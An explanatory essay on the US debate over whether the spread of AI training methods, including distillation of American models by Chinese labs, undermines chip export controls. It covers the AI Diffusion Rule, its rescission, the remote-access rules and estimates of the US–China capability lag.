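# The US debate over whether the spread of AI algorithms undermines chip export controls

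## The chip controls and the AI Diffusion Rule

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China to slow Chinese AI development. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, requires sellers to obtain a licence, and for most of that time its default has been to refuse. The policy assumes that compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, is scarce, and that developers with less of it will build weaker systems.

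Critics in the United States doubt that chip controls can hold China back for long. Developers keep finding methods that reach a given level of performance with less compute, and these methods spread to other laboratories, a process called algorithmic diffusion. If Chinese laboratories adopt them quickly, the critics argue, they will catch up with fewer chips, and American firms will have lost a large market for little benefit. Defenders answer that everyone gains access to better methods, and that the side with more chips benefits more from them.

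The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 concerned the spread of chips and finished models around the world, which is what "diffusion" means in its title. It did not concern the spread of algorithms.

### What the chips do, and why a government can control them

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training starts with random weights. The computer predicts the next piece of a text, compares the prediction with what came next, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Repeating this over trillions of words takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. The Diffusion Rule set its threshold for the largest models at 10^26 operations. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip when BIS wrote the rule, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its rated speed, so a single chip would take about 3,000 years to reach the threshold.

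Developers split the work of training a large model among tens of thousands of chips, which constantly exchange partial results, so the speed of the links between chips matters as well as the speed of the chips themselves. Running a finished model takes far less arithmetic per answer, but that arithmetic is repeated for every user and every task. Compute also limits how many experiments a laboratory can run in search of better methods.

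Chips are physical objects, and few firms can make the advanced ones. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. American software and equipment are used at several stages, which gives Washington a legal basis for controlling chips that never enter the United States. Under the "foreign direct product" provision, a chip made abroad falls under US jurisdiction if it is the direct product of listed American technology, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. The wording appears in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the rule in an archive of AI laws. Ideas are harder to control, because an engineer can carry a training method across a border without a shipment, a customs form or a supplier, and nobody can take it back afterwards.

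### The first thresholds and the H800

The October 2022 rule restricted chips that exceeded both a processing power threshold and an interconnect bandwidth threshold. BIS measures processing power with a score now called total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers the chip works on. The threshold was 4,800, and the H100 scores about 15,800. Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, and its threshold was 600 gigabytes per second.

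A chip that failed only one of the two tests could go to China without a licence. Nvidia's A800 and H800 were such chips, developed to comply with the controls, according to the trade publication Export Compliance Daily. The H800 had the same silicon and peak arithmetic speed as the H100, according to the web book *The Fab visualizations*, but Nvidia had slowed its links to other chips. Slower links hinder large training runs, but good engineering can partly compensate, and the Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its best-known models on H800s.

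BIS closed the gap a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). According to BIS's summary, the new rule dropped interconnect bandwidth from the definition, so 4,800 TPP alone was enough to make a chip restricted. It also added a second test, for chips with at least 1,600 TPP and a high "performance density", meaning processing power relative to the area of the chip. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, says officials probably worried that Chinese companies would buy weaker chips in larger numbers, but that a threshold of 1,600 TPP alone would also have caught gaming chips and discontinued products that the government did not want to control.

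For about a year, the controls allowed the export of chips nearly as useful for training as the ones they blocked. Any assessment of the controls based on Chinese results from those chips needs to account for this.

### What the AI Diffusion Rule would have done

The 2022 and 2023 rules dealt mainly with China and a limited set of other countries. Buyers elsewhere could still acquire chips and pass them on, or build data centres for Chinese customers. In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to cover the whole world with the AI Diffusion Rule. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, published the rule on 15 January 2025 (volume 90, page 4544). The notice, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), made the rule effective from 13 January but gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it.

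Under the AI Diffusion Rule, exporting an advanced AI chip to any destination would by default require a licence. The rule then used exceptions and review policies to sort countries into three groups.

- Eighteen allies and partners, among them Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based and located there could import chips without a licence once they had signed a certification.
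- Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, together with Macau. BIS would continue to presume denial, whatever the quantity.
- Everyone else, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland. BIS would presume approval until the country reached a cap, and after that it would refuse.

The cap was 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put this at about 50,000 advanced chips, or 100,000 for a government that signed an agreement aligning its export controls and security standards with Washington's. Orders of up to roughly 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count towards the cap.

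The largest buyers could get chips outside the 50,000-chip country cap, so the rule was less strict than that figure suggests. A company from the middle group that met the security standards could apply for "validated end user" status and buy up to 320,000 chips over two years without counting towards its country's cap. Companies from the United States and the allied countries could get a single authorisation covering most of the world. In exchange, they had to keep at least 75% of their advanced chips in the United States and the allied group, and no more than 7% in any one other country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States.

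The conditions for this status included round-the-clock guard patrols or intrusion detection, as well as a ban on windows in server areas. Applicants also had to show that they did not depend on advanced chips from Chinese suppliers.

The second part of the rule controlled model weights, since a thief who copies a finished model's weights gets the benefit of the training without needing the chips. Under BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), exporting the weights of a closed model (one whose developer does not publish them) would require a licence if training had taken 10^26 operations or more. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were exempt. So were closed models less capable than the best open one, even above that threshold. As open models improved, more closed models would therefore have become exempt. BIS in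 effect accepted that it could not control a capability that was already free to download.

The text barely mentions algorithms. Its guidelines required approved data centres to protect "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training" as carefully as the weights of advanced models, but explicitly did not prevent the intentional publication of weights, data or code. The guidelines would therefore have given some protection against theft from a server, but only to methods that were kept secret.

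BIS and the White House described the rule's aims in terms of where the hardware would be located. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in the BIS announcement that the rule would keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced models in the United States and closely allied countries, while American AI spread elsewhere. The stated dangers were weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. BIS added in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that a three-year schedule of caps would give industry predictability while limiting the spread of the largest clusters.

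Harithas (2025), writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, read the caps as BIS's admission that it could not police every data centre and reseller. On this reading, BIS could still use the caps to reduce the surplus of chips that might leak to China. Harithas also read the rule as meant to keep the middle group at least a generation behind the most advanced models.

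The caps alone would have only loosely limited the training of such models outside the allied group. A country that pooled its whole allowance of 50,000 H100s in one place could have trained a model at the threshold of 10^26 operations. That would take a little over three weeks at the chips' rated speed, though it might take two months at the lower efficiency of real training runs. A separate, firmer condition forbade approved companies to train such models outside the allied group without permission.

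### The rescission

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule and told enforcement officials not to enforce it. According to BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the requirements "would have stifled American innovation and saddled companies with burdensome new regulatory requirements". BIS said the rule would also have damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". Several partner governments and industry figures, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had protested on much the same grounds.

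The announcement did not list algorithmic diffusion among the reasons for the rescission. It did not claim that Chinese laboratories had learned to do without the chips, although newspapers had widely reported that claim after DeepSeek's releases that winter. The rescission is therefore poor evidence that the government had come to think compute mattered less. The controls on China itself stayed in place, as the law firm Kirkland (2025) told its clients, and on the same day as the announcement BIS warned companies about the consequences of letting American chips train Chinese models.

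BIS promised a regulation to formalise the rescission and a replacement to follow, but progress on both was slow. BIS sent a draft to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported. In May the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect a year after its supposed end. GAO knew of no formal step towards repeal. It also held that the press release was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress, because it suspended enforcement for everyone.

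The rollback left it unclear whether BIS's 2023 licence requirement still covered the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and BIS had to issue guidance on 31 May 2026 confirming that it did, according to the legal note *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

The formal rescission came only in November 2026, in a rule on another subject, which stated that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". A few parts of the Diffusion Rule remain in effect. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product provision. No new system of tiers and caps has replaced the old one.

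### The H20, the H200 and rented chips

While the Diffusion Rule went unenforced, US policy on direct sales to China changed more than once. After the 2023 correction, Nvidia had designed another chip for the Chinese market, the H20, which has far less arithmetic power than the H100 but has fast memory, so it is suited to running trained models. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence, which stopped the sales. In July the government said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue from those sales.

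Allowing sales of the H200 was a larger step. The chip matches the H100 in arithmetic, scoring more than three times the 2022 threshold, and has more and faster memory. President Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow its sale to China. On 15 January 2026 BIS published *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which moved applications for the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), a summary by an infrastructure company, lists a 25% tariff and a 50% cap on volume among the terms. The Federal Register text also requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment before it leaves the United States, and requires applicants to name any remote users based in China and seven other places.

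That last condition pointed to a gap that had existed from the start. In 2009 BIS had advised that renting out computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this view in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore lawfully rent the same chip in a data centre in a third country.

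BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, targets this practice. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that supplies a "significant" volume of compute to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, roughly 760 H100s. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by spreading chips across them. The licence requirement also applies when a data centre takes on such customers after the chips have arrived. BIS reviews licence applications case by case, and it exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

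Data centres that already served Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion to China. American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt from this requirement. It revives a small part of the Diffusion Rule, which would have applied to most of the world.

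The House of Representatives also voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring rented chips under export control by statute, according to Introl. The November rule does much the same by regulation, which a later administration could rewrite without Congress. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

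## How algorithmic advances reach Chinese laboratories

Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek brought algorithmic diffusion into the argument over chip controls. V3, released in December 2024, performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models of the time. R1, released on 20 January 2025, works through a problem in written steps before answering, like OpenAI's o1 from a few months earlier. A week later, US shares lost over $1 trillion in value (Meyer, 2025, *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*). Investors had begun to wonder whether AI developers needed so many chips.

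### What V3 and R1 showed

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, chips with slowed links that Nvidia could sell to China until late 2023. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the training run at 2.788 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour) and the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rent of $2 per GPU-hour. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American model that performed about as well or slightly worse, took 30.84 million GPU-hours on the better H100.

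Most of that elevenfold saving comes from V3's "mixture of experts" design. V3 has 671 billion weights, most of them divided into groups called experts, and uses only 37 billion for each token (a short piece of text). Llama uses all 405 billion of its weights for every token, eleven times as many. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight per token, so V3's 14.8 trillion tokens required about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the Diffusion Rule's threshold.

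DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are faster to process than the usual 16-bit ones. It scheduled the work so that chips kept calculating while data travelled between them, which avoided most of the delay from the H800's slow links. The reported total is credible, though some observers doubted it. The standard formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predict about 2.5 million GPU-hours for a model of this design.

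The $5.576 million covers only V3's final training run. DeepSeek stated that it excludes earlier research and trial experiments. It also excludes salaries and the purchase of the chips, which would have cost tens of millions of dollars. Press reports, including Meyer's, wrongly gave the $5.576 million as the cost of R1, which was V3 with further training. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training took 3.4 × 10^24 operations for V3 and 4.0 × 10^24 in total for R1, so the further training added perhaps a fifth.

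OpenAI released the first versions of o1 on 12 September 2024, and R1 followed a little over four months later. By then OpenAI had also released the full o1, which probably outperformed R1. R1 has 139 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, compared with 143 for the full o1 and 137 for o1-mini, the small version released in September.

### Papers, people and independent discovery

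Much of what DeepSeek used was already public. V3 keeps the Transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017, and DeepSeek's report cites earlier American papers on mixtures of experts. A laboratory can learn more from open weights than from a paper, because its engineers can run the model, inspect it and train it further. The evidence that laboratories draw on public work is good, since researchers cite what they borrow. But public work includes only what the leading laboratories choose to release, and they have become more secretive. Nolan (2025) noted in *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'* that OpenAI hid o1's actual reasoning from users.

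Researchers spread knowledge that papers omit when they talk at conferences or change employers. A remark that some approach failed can save a competitor months of experiments. These exchanges leave little public record, so any estimate of how much they matter is close to guesswork.

DeepSeek also made its own discoveries. Training a mixture of experts tends to overload some experts and leave others idle. The usual remedy penalises imbalance during training, which makes the model worse if the penalty is too strong. DeepSeek instead adjusts a small number for each expert after every training step to steer text away from the busy ones. It also described V3 as the first demonstration of 8-bit training on an extremely large model.

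DeepSeek's R1 is harder to classify. DeepSeek relied on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The company may have worked out most of the method alone, but OpenAI's o1 had already shown that a reasoning model was worth building, and a laboratory needs fewer experiments when it knows that something can be done.

Ideas also flow from China to the United States. DeepSeek published V3's methods and weights, and American laboratories could apply them with far more chips than DeepSeek had. David Sacks, whom President Trump had just appointed to advise on AI and cryptocurrency, expected these laboratories to "learn and adopt those efficiency techniques as well".

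### Distillation

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions, collects the answers and trains another model on them. Companies routinely do this to make cheaper versions of their own models, and DeepSeek openly used it to pass the reasoning style of an R1 model on to V3. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model in violation of that competitor's terms of service.

Sacks made that accusation on 28 January 2025, in an interview reported in Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*. He said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had "distilled the knowledge out of OpenAI's models", and he estimated that the United States had "somewhere between a three and six month lead". He expected American companies to start blocking distillation within months, which "would definitely slow down some of these copycat models". He said there were "still great advantages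 to having a lot of chips" and called data centres essential for scaling compute.

Sacks did not describe the evidence, and OpenAI declined to give Nolan any details. Nolan also pointed out that OpenAI would struggle to prove what DeepSeek had done without access to DeepSeek's internal data.

If Sacks was right, R1 is weaker evidence against chip controls than it first appeared. A distilled model shows that a laboratory could copy a capability, not that it could have developed one with few chips, because another company had already paid for the experiments and training behind the original. A laboratory that depends on copying will also find it hard to overtake its rivals. But cheap copying also weakens the controls, because it shortens the lead that the United States gets from withholding chips and chip licensing does not prevent it.

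Distillation could not have replaced most of the compute used to train DeepSeek's V3. Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, took 2.664 million of V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours. The later stage, in which DeepSeek distilled its own R1 model, took 5,000 GPU-hours. If DeepSeek copied from OpenAI at that stage, it saved research effort but very little training compute.

More public evidence appeared in February 2026, when Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these and DeepSeek for about 150,000. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

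In an April memo, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that foreign organisations, mainly in China, were distilling American models on an industrial scale (Michigan Public, 2026). That week a House committee advanced a bill that would require the government to list the companies responsible and would authorise sanctions against them. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai thought the memo reflected a deeper American unease about China's progress, especially its open models.

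Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). This evidence matters because it does not come from the American companies that complain of being copied.

How much the Chinese laboratories gained from distillation is still unclear. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* concluded in spring 2026 that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any one laboratory. It also cited an analysis of how capabilities spread, in which a few laboratories extract them and others in China pick them up from published techniques and open weights. Sanctions on the first group would not stop the others from doing this.

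Anthropic, which supports export controls, argues that distillation strengthens the case for them because doing it at scale takes advanced chips. This argument is only partly convincing, because training on the distilled text takes little compute. Even if each of the 16 million exchanges ran to 10,000 tokens, they would total about 1% of the text on which DeepSeek trained V3. The chips matter more for building a model good enough to learn from the answers, and for reinforcement learning afterwards.

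Sacks predicted that blocking would slow the copying. If it has, it took longer than he expected, since Anthropic was still uncovering large campaigns a year later. In late November 2026, The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* reported delays to flagship Chinese models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.5. It attributed the delays to tighter blocking by OpenAI and Anthropic and to the new American rule on rented chips.

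Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources. Because the chip curbs and the crackdown on distillation tightened at about the same time, the delays do not show how much blocking distillation achieves by itself.

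### How quickly methods improve

According to older estimates of algorithmic efficiency, which covered language models up to 2023, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 operations today would take an eighth as many in two years. The estimates were based on how well models predict text, and they predate reasoning models such as o1 and R1.

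Epoch AI's figures for individual models allow a rough check on more recent progress. GPT-4, from March 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train and scores 126 on the index. The March 2025 version of V3 took about a sixth of that compute and scores 137. A sixfold fall in two years means a halving about every nine months. Because V3 was also much better, the halving time for equal performance must have been shorter, at least between these two models. This is only one comparison, however, and the GPT-4 compute figure is an estimate from outside OpenAI.

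Another way to measure progress is to hold compute roughly constant and see how far performance rises. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, took about as much training compute as R1 and scores 145, six points more. At the rate of 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured after o1, the world's best models gained about 11 points in the nearly ten months between the two releases. Chinese developers thus improved at about half the pace of the frontier with almost no increase in training compute. Some of that gain may have come from distillation, so it may overstate the improvement in methods.

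### How far behind Chinese models are

The capability lag is the time between the leader reaching a level of performance and the follower reaching it. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. The data end around the beginning of 2026.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), put the lag at about eight months when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro that April. It treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model *i* has an ability θ_i, each task *j* has a difficulty δ_j, and the probability that the model solves the task is

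p_ij = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − δ_j)).

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, then finds when American models first reached the Chinese model's ability. V4's estimated ability was level with that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own results put V4 only about two months behind. This differs from CAISI's estimate mainly because of the choice of tests. On a public mathematics competition, V4 scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. A developer can tune a model to well-known tests, deliberately or not, and CAISI committed to its tests before it saw any results. CAISI and BIS are both part of the Commerce Department, but CAISI's method is open enough to make its estimate more reliable than DeepSeek's.

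Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 reported a gap of 2.7% between the top American and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global (2026). The Index has drawn this comparison from Arena, a website where visitors choose between two anonymous answers. The leading models score around 1,500 there, so 2.7% is about 40 points, which means that visitors prefer the American answer about 56% of the time. Many visitors ask questions that both models handle well, so the gap is a poor measure of how the models compare on difficult work. Estimating how many months the Chinese models are behind would also require knowing how fast the scores rise.

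Other percentages have the same weakness. According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put the shortfall at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state-run China Daily, put the shortfall at around 3% in October.

Some analysts declared that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, had closed the gap with US models. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that it had ended the usual lag of six to eight months, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) found that, on the 35 tests that Moonshot published, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 but the newer Claude Fable 5 on only 12.

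Government testers found a wider gap in cybersecurity. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In *On Kimi K3*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz put the overall lag at four months or more, with six as his best guess.

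The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model to build K3. Distillation could explain why K3 did better on common tests than on unusual ones, but so could tuning the model to the common tests.

The lag in months seems to have shrunk during 2026. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AI Security Institute measured a lag in cybersecurity of four to seven months for recent open models, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

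The gap in capability has changed much less than the gap in months. Epoch AI's average gap of four months corresponds to eight points on its index. At the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was about nine points ahead of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, one of the strongest Chinese models. Frontier models used to take about seven months to gain eight points and now take about four, so most of the apparent catching up comes from faster progress at the frontier.

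## The case that compute still decides

Defenders of chip controls argue that a follower can make rapid progress without narrowing the gap with the leader, because the same methods help both.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown set out the argument in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), more than a year before DeepSeek's R1. They treat a model's performance as a function of the money spent on training compute. Cheaper chips and more efficient algorithms both increase the performance that a given sum buys. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

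More efficient algorithms have an access effect, because a given level of performance costs less and more developers can reach it. They also have a performance effect, because any developer, rich or poor, can train a better model on the same budget. Suppose nobody can yet train a model with some capability. As efficiency rises, the largest investor can do so first, followed by a mid-sized company and eventually an individual. By the time an individual can, the largest investor's models are far more capable.

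This simple version assumes that everyone gets new methods at the same time, keeps spending constant and uses only models they trained themselves. In practice, large laboratories widen their lead by keeping some methods secret and raising their spending faster than others. Followers can catch up somewhat by downloading open-weight models or stealing closed ones.

The performance effect also fades on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further improvement has been worth little since. Followers catch up on tasks like this. But Pilz and colleagues point out that a small edge can be very valuable where rivals compete directly, as in financial trading. The same is probably true of cyberattack and defence, one of the US government's stated worries.

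*DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND, applied the two effects to DeepSeek within weeks of R1's release. It argued that DeepSeek had recreated an existing capability with less compute, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which each had hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, could use the same discoveries to train stronger models. Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* adds that, on existing trends, the final training run for a model at GPT-4's level should have cost about $3 million by early 2025. V3's $5.6 million training run therefore did not show that DeepSeek no longer needed compute.

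### From secrets to data centres

Gregory Allen, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), used this to argue for export controls in March 2025. In CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, he doubts that American companies can keep their methods secret. He fears that AI may come to resemble a drug industry without patents, in which inventing is expensive, copying is cheap and inventors struggle to recover their costs.

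A copied model still needs chips to run. A company with more chips can serve more users and let a model work longer on each problem. Allen therefore thinks competitive advantage could be shifting from "a secret that one keeps" to "an asset that one controls", by which he means data centres.

Janet Egan made a broader version of the argument that July in *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank. Egan argued that training, deployment and the experiments that lead to new methods all depend on compute. If more chips produce more discoveries, the leader in compute should also tend to lead in algorithms. Egan expected these advantages to reinforce one another and the gap between the United States and China to widen.

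RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts more weight on deployment, comparing compute to factory equipment. A firm with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it cannot make many products or supply a large market. China could likewise put enough chips into one project to train a competitive model and still have too few to run AI across its economy. If AI systems come to do the work of remote employees, a country with ten times the compute can run ten times as many of them.

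If the case for controls depends on how many AI workers each country can run, it is harder to refute, because a Chinese model as good as the best American one would no longer count against it. This also changes what the controls are for, since having more AI workers does little to stop a rival from using one very capable model in a weapons programme.

None of these writers expects chips to secure a permanent lead. Allen calls it "unrealistic to expect a lead of more than a year or two", even under extremely aggressive controls. He also doubts that BIS can enforce them, since it had fewer than 600 employees to police all American exports with both civilian and military uses. Egan warns that relying too heavily on restrictions could alienate allies and encourage rival supply chains. She recommends combining controls with an effort to sell American AI abroad.

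### How long a lead chips can buy

A simple calculation shows how a large compute advantage can produce a short lag. Suppose performance depends on "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. The leader has *k* times as much compute as the follower. Each year, both sides' compute grows by a factor of *g* and methods become *a* times as efficient. The follower gets each method *d* years after the leader.

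At time *t* the leader's effective compute is proportional to g^t × a^t. After a lag of *L* years, the follower's is proportional to (1/k) × g^(t+L) × a^(t+L−d). Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives

L = (ln k + d·ln a) / (ln g + ln a).

Allen cites Epoch AI's estimates that algorithms improve threefold and compute grows 4.6-fold each year. Those values give the following lag in months.

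| Leader's advantage in compute | Ideas spread at once | Ideas take four months | Ideas take a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10.5 | 12.2 | 15.6 |
| 3 times | 5.0 | 6.7 | 10.0 |

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is only about a year behind, so a short lag does not show that chips are unimportant. Secrecy that delays the spread of ideas by a year also adds about five months to the lag, roughly as much as raising the leader's compute advantage from threefold to tenfold.

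The same arithmetic limits what controls can achieve. Effective compute grows almost 14-fold a year, so each extra year of lead requires a compute ratio almost 14 times as large. If ideas take four months to spread, a two-year lead would require a ratio of about 130.

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, is more optimistic. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* puts the lead at seven months and says closing the loopholes could stretch it to years. On these numbers, controls could extend the lead that far only by slowing the growth of Chinese compute. If that growth stopped, a tenfold ratio and a four-month delay would mean a 29-month lag, which would keep lengthening.

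Some evidence from the previous section fits the formula. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, a laboratory whose compute stays constant should improve at about 42% of the frontier's pace. The actual pace from R1 to Kimi K2 Thinking was about 55% of the frontier's, and distillation could explain the difference.

Other models of diffusion are less favorable to the controls. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of agreements to restrain AI development, models a follower that does its own research and also closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month by learning from the leader. The further behind the follower falls, the more it learns each month, so if the leader's research is steadily faster, the gap grows for a while and then levels off. Tighter chip controls would make the gap level off at a larger size, but they would not make it grow indefinitely.

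### Whether better methods need more chips

The formula assumes that a new method multiplies everyone's compute by the same factor. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* tests this by separating methods that help at any scale from those that help mainly at large scale. The researchers trained language models with about 50 million and 110 million weights, changing one component at a time, and compared how much training each version needed to reach a given error.

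Two general methods, layer normalisation and rotary position embeddings, made the smaller model over 1.8 times as efficient and the larger one about 1.4 times. Two methods meant for large models reduced efficiency at the small scale. Sparse attention, which lets each word draw on only some of the words before it, cut efficiency to 0.52 of the baseline in the smaller model and 0.96 in the larger. The results point in the direction the theory predicts, but both models were tiny, and neither of the large-scale methods clearly improved efficiency at either size.

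Historically, the largest gains came from methods that need scale: 20- to 50-fold for the Transformer and seven- to 11-fold for mixtures of experts. General methods, which do not need scale, each gave less than twofold by the same measure. The researchers still conclude that hardware controls cannot stop all progress, because general methods would continue to improve models even if compute were frozen.

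Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found stronger evidence that scale matters. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain in small models. They then compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one.

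They estimate that two changes account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. These are the Transformer and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from, and the benefits of both grow with scale. The estimate relies on a long extrapolation, since their largest model had 29 million weights and V3 has 671 billion.

If the pattern holds at the frontier, followers get less from each new idea than the formula assumes, and the lag is longer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms bring no further gain until a developer has enough compute to use them.

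Leading Chinese laboratories, however, have enough compute to benefit from methods that need scale. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, mixtures of experts help most above 10^23 operations, and DeepSeek used about 30 times that many for V3. A need for scale hurts universities much more than it hurts DeepSeek or Alibaba. It would matter more for China if the next important methods helped only at a scale that its laboratories could not reach.

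### How much compute each side has

Published estimates differ even on which country has more computing capacity. RAND's May 2025 commentary includes a chart that gives the United States 77% of compute capacity and China 12%, a ratio of about six, but its text gives the ratio as "roughly 10 times". CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas, projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million at the end of 2025, a ratio of about three. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) cites a white paper from a Chinese government institute that puts China ahead, with 39% of "intelligent computing capacity" to America's 31%.

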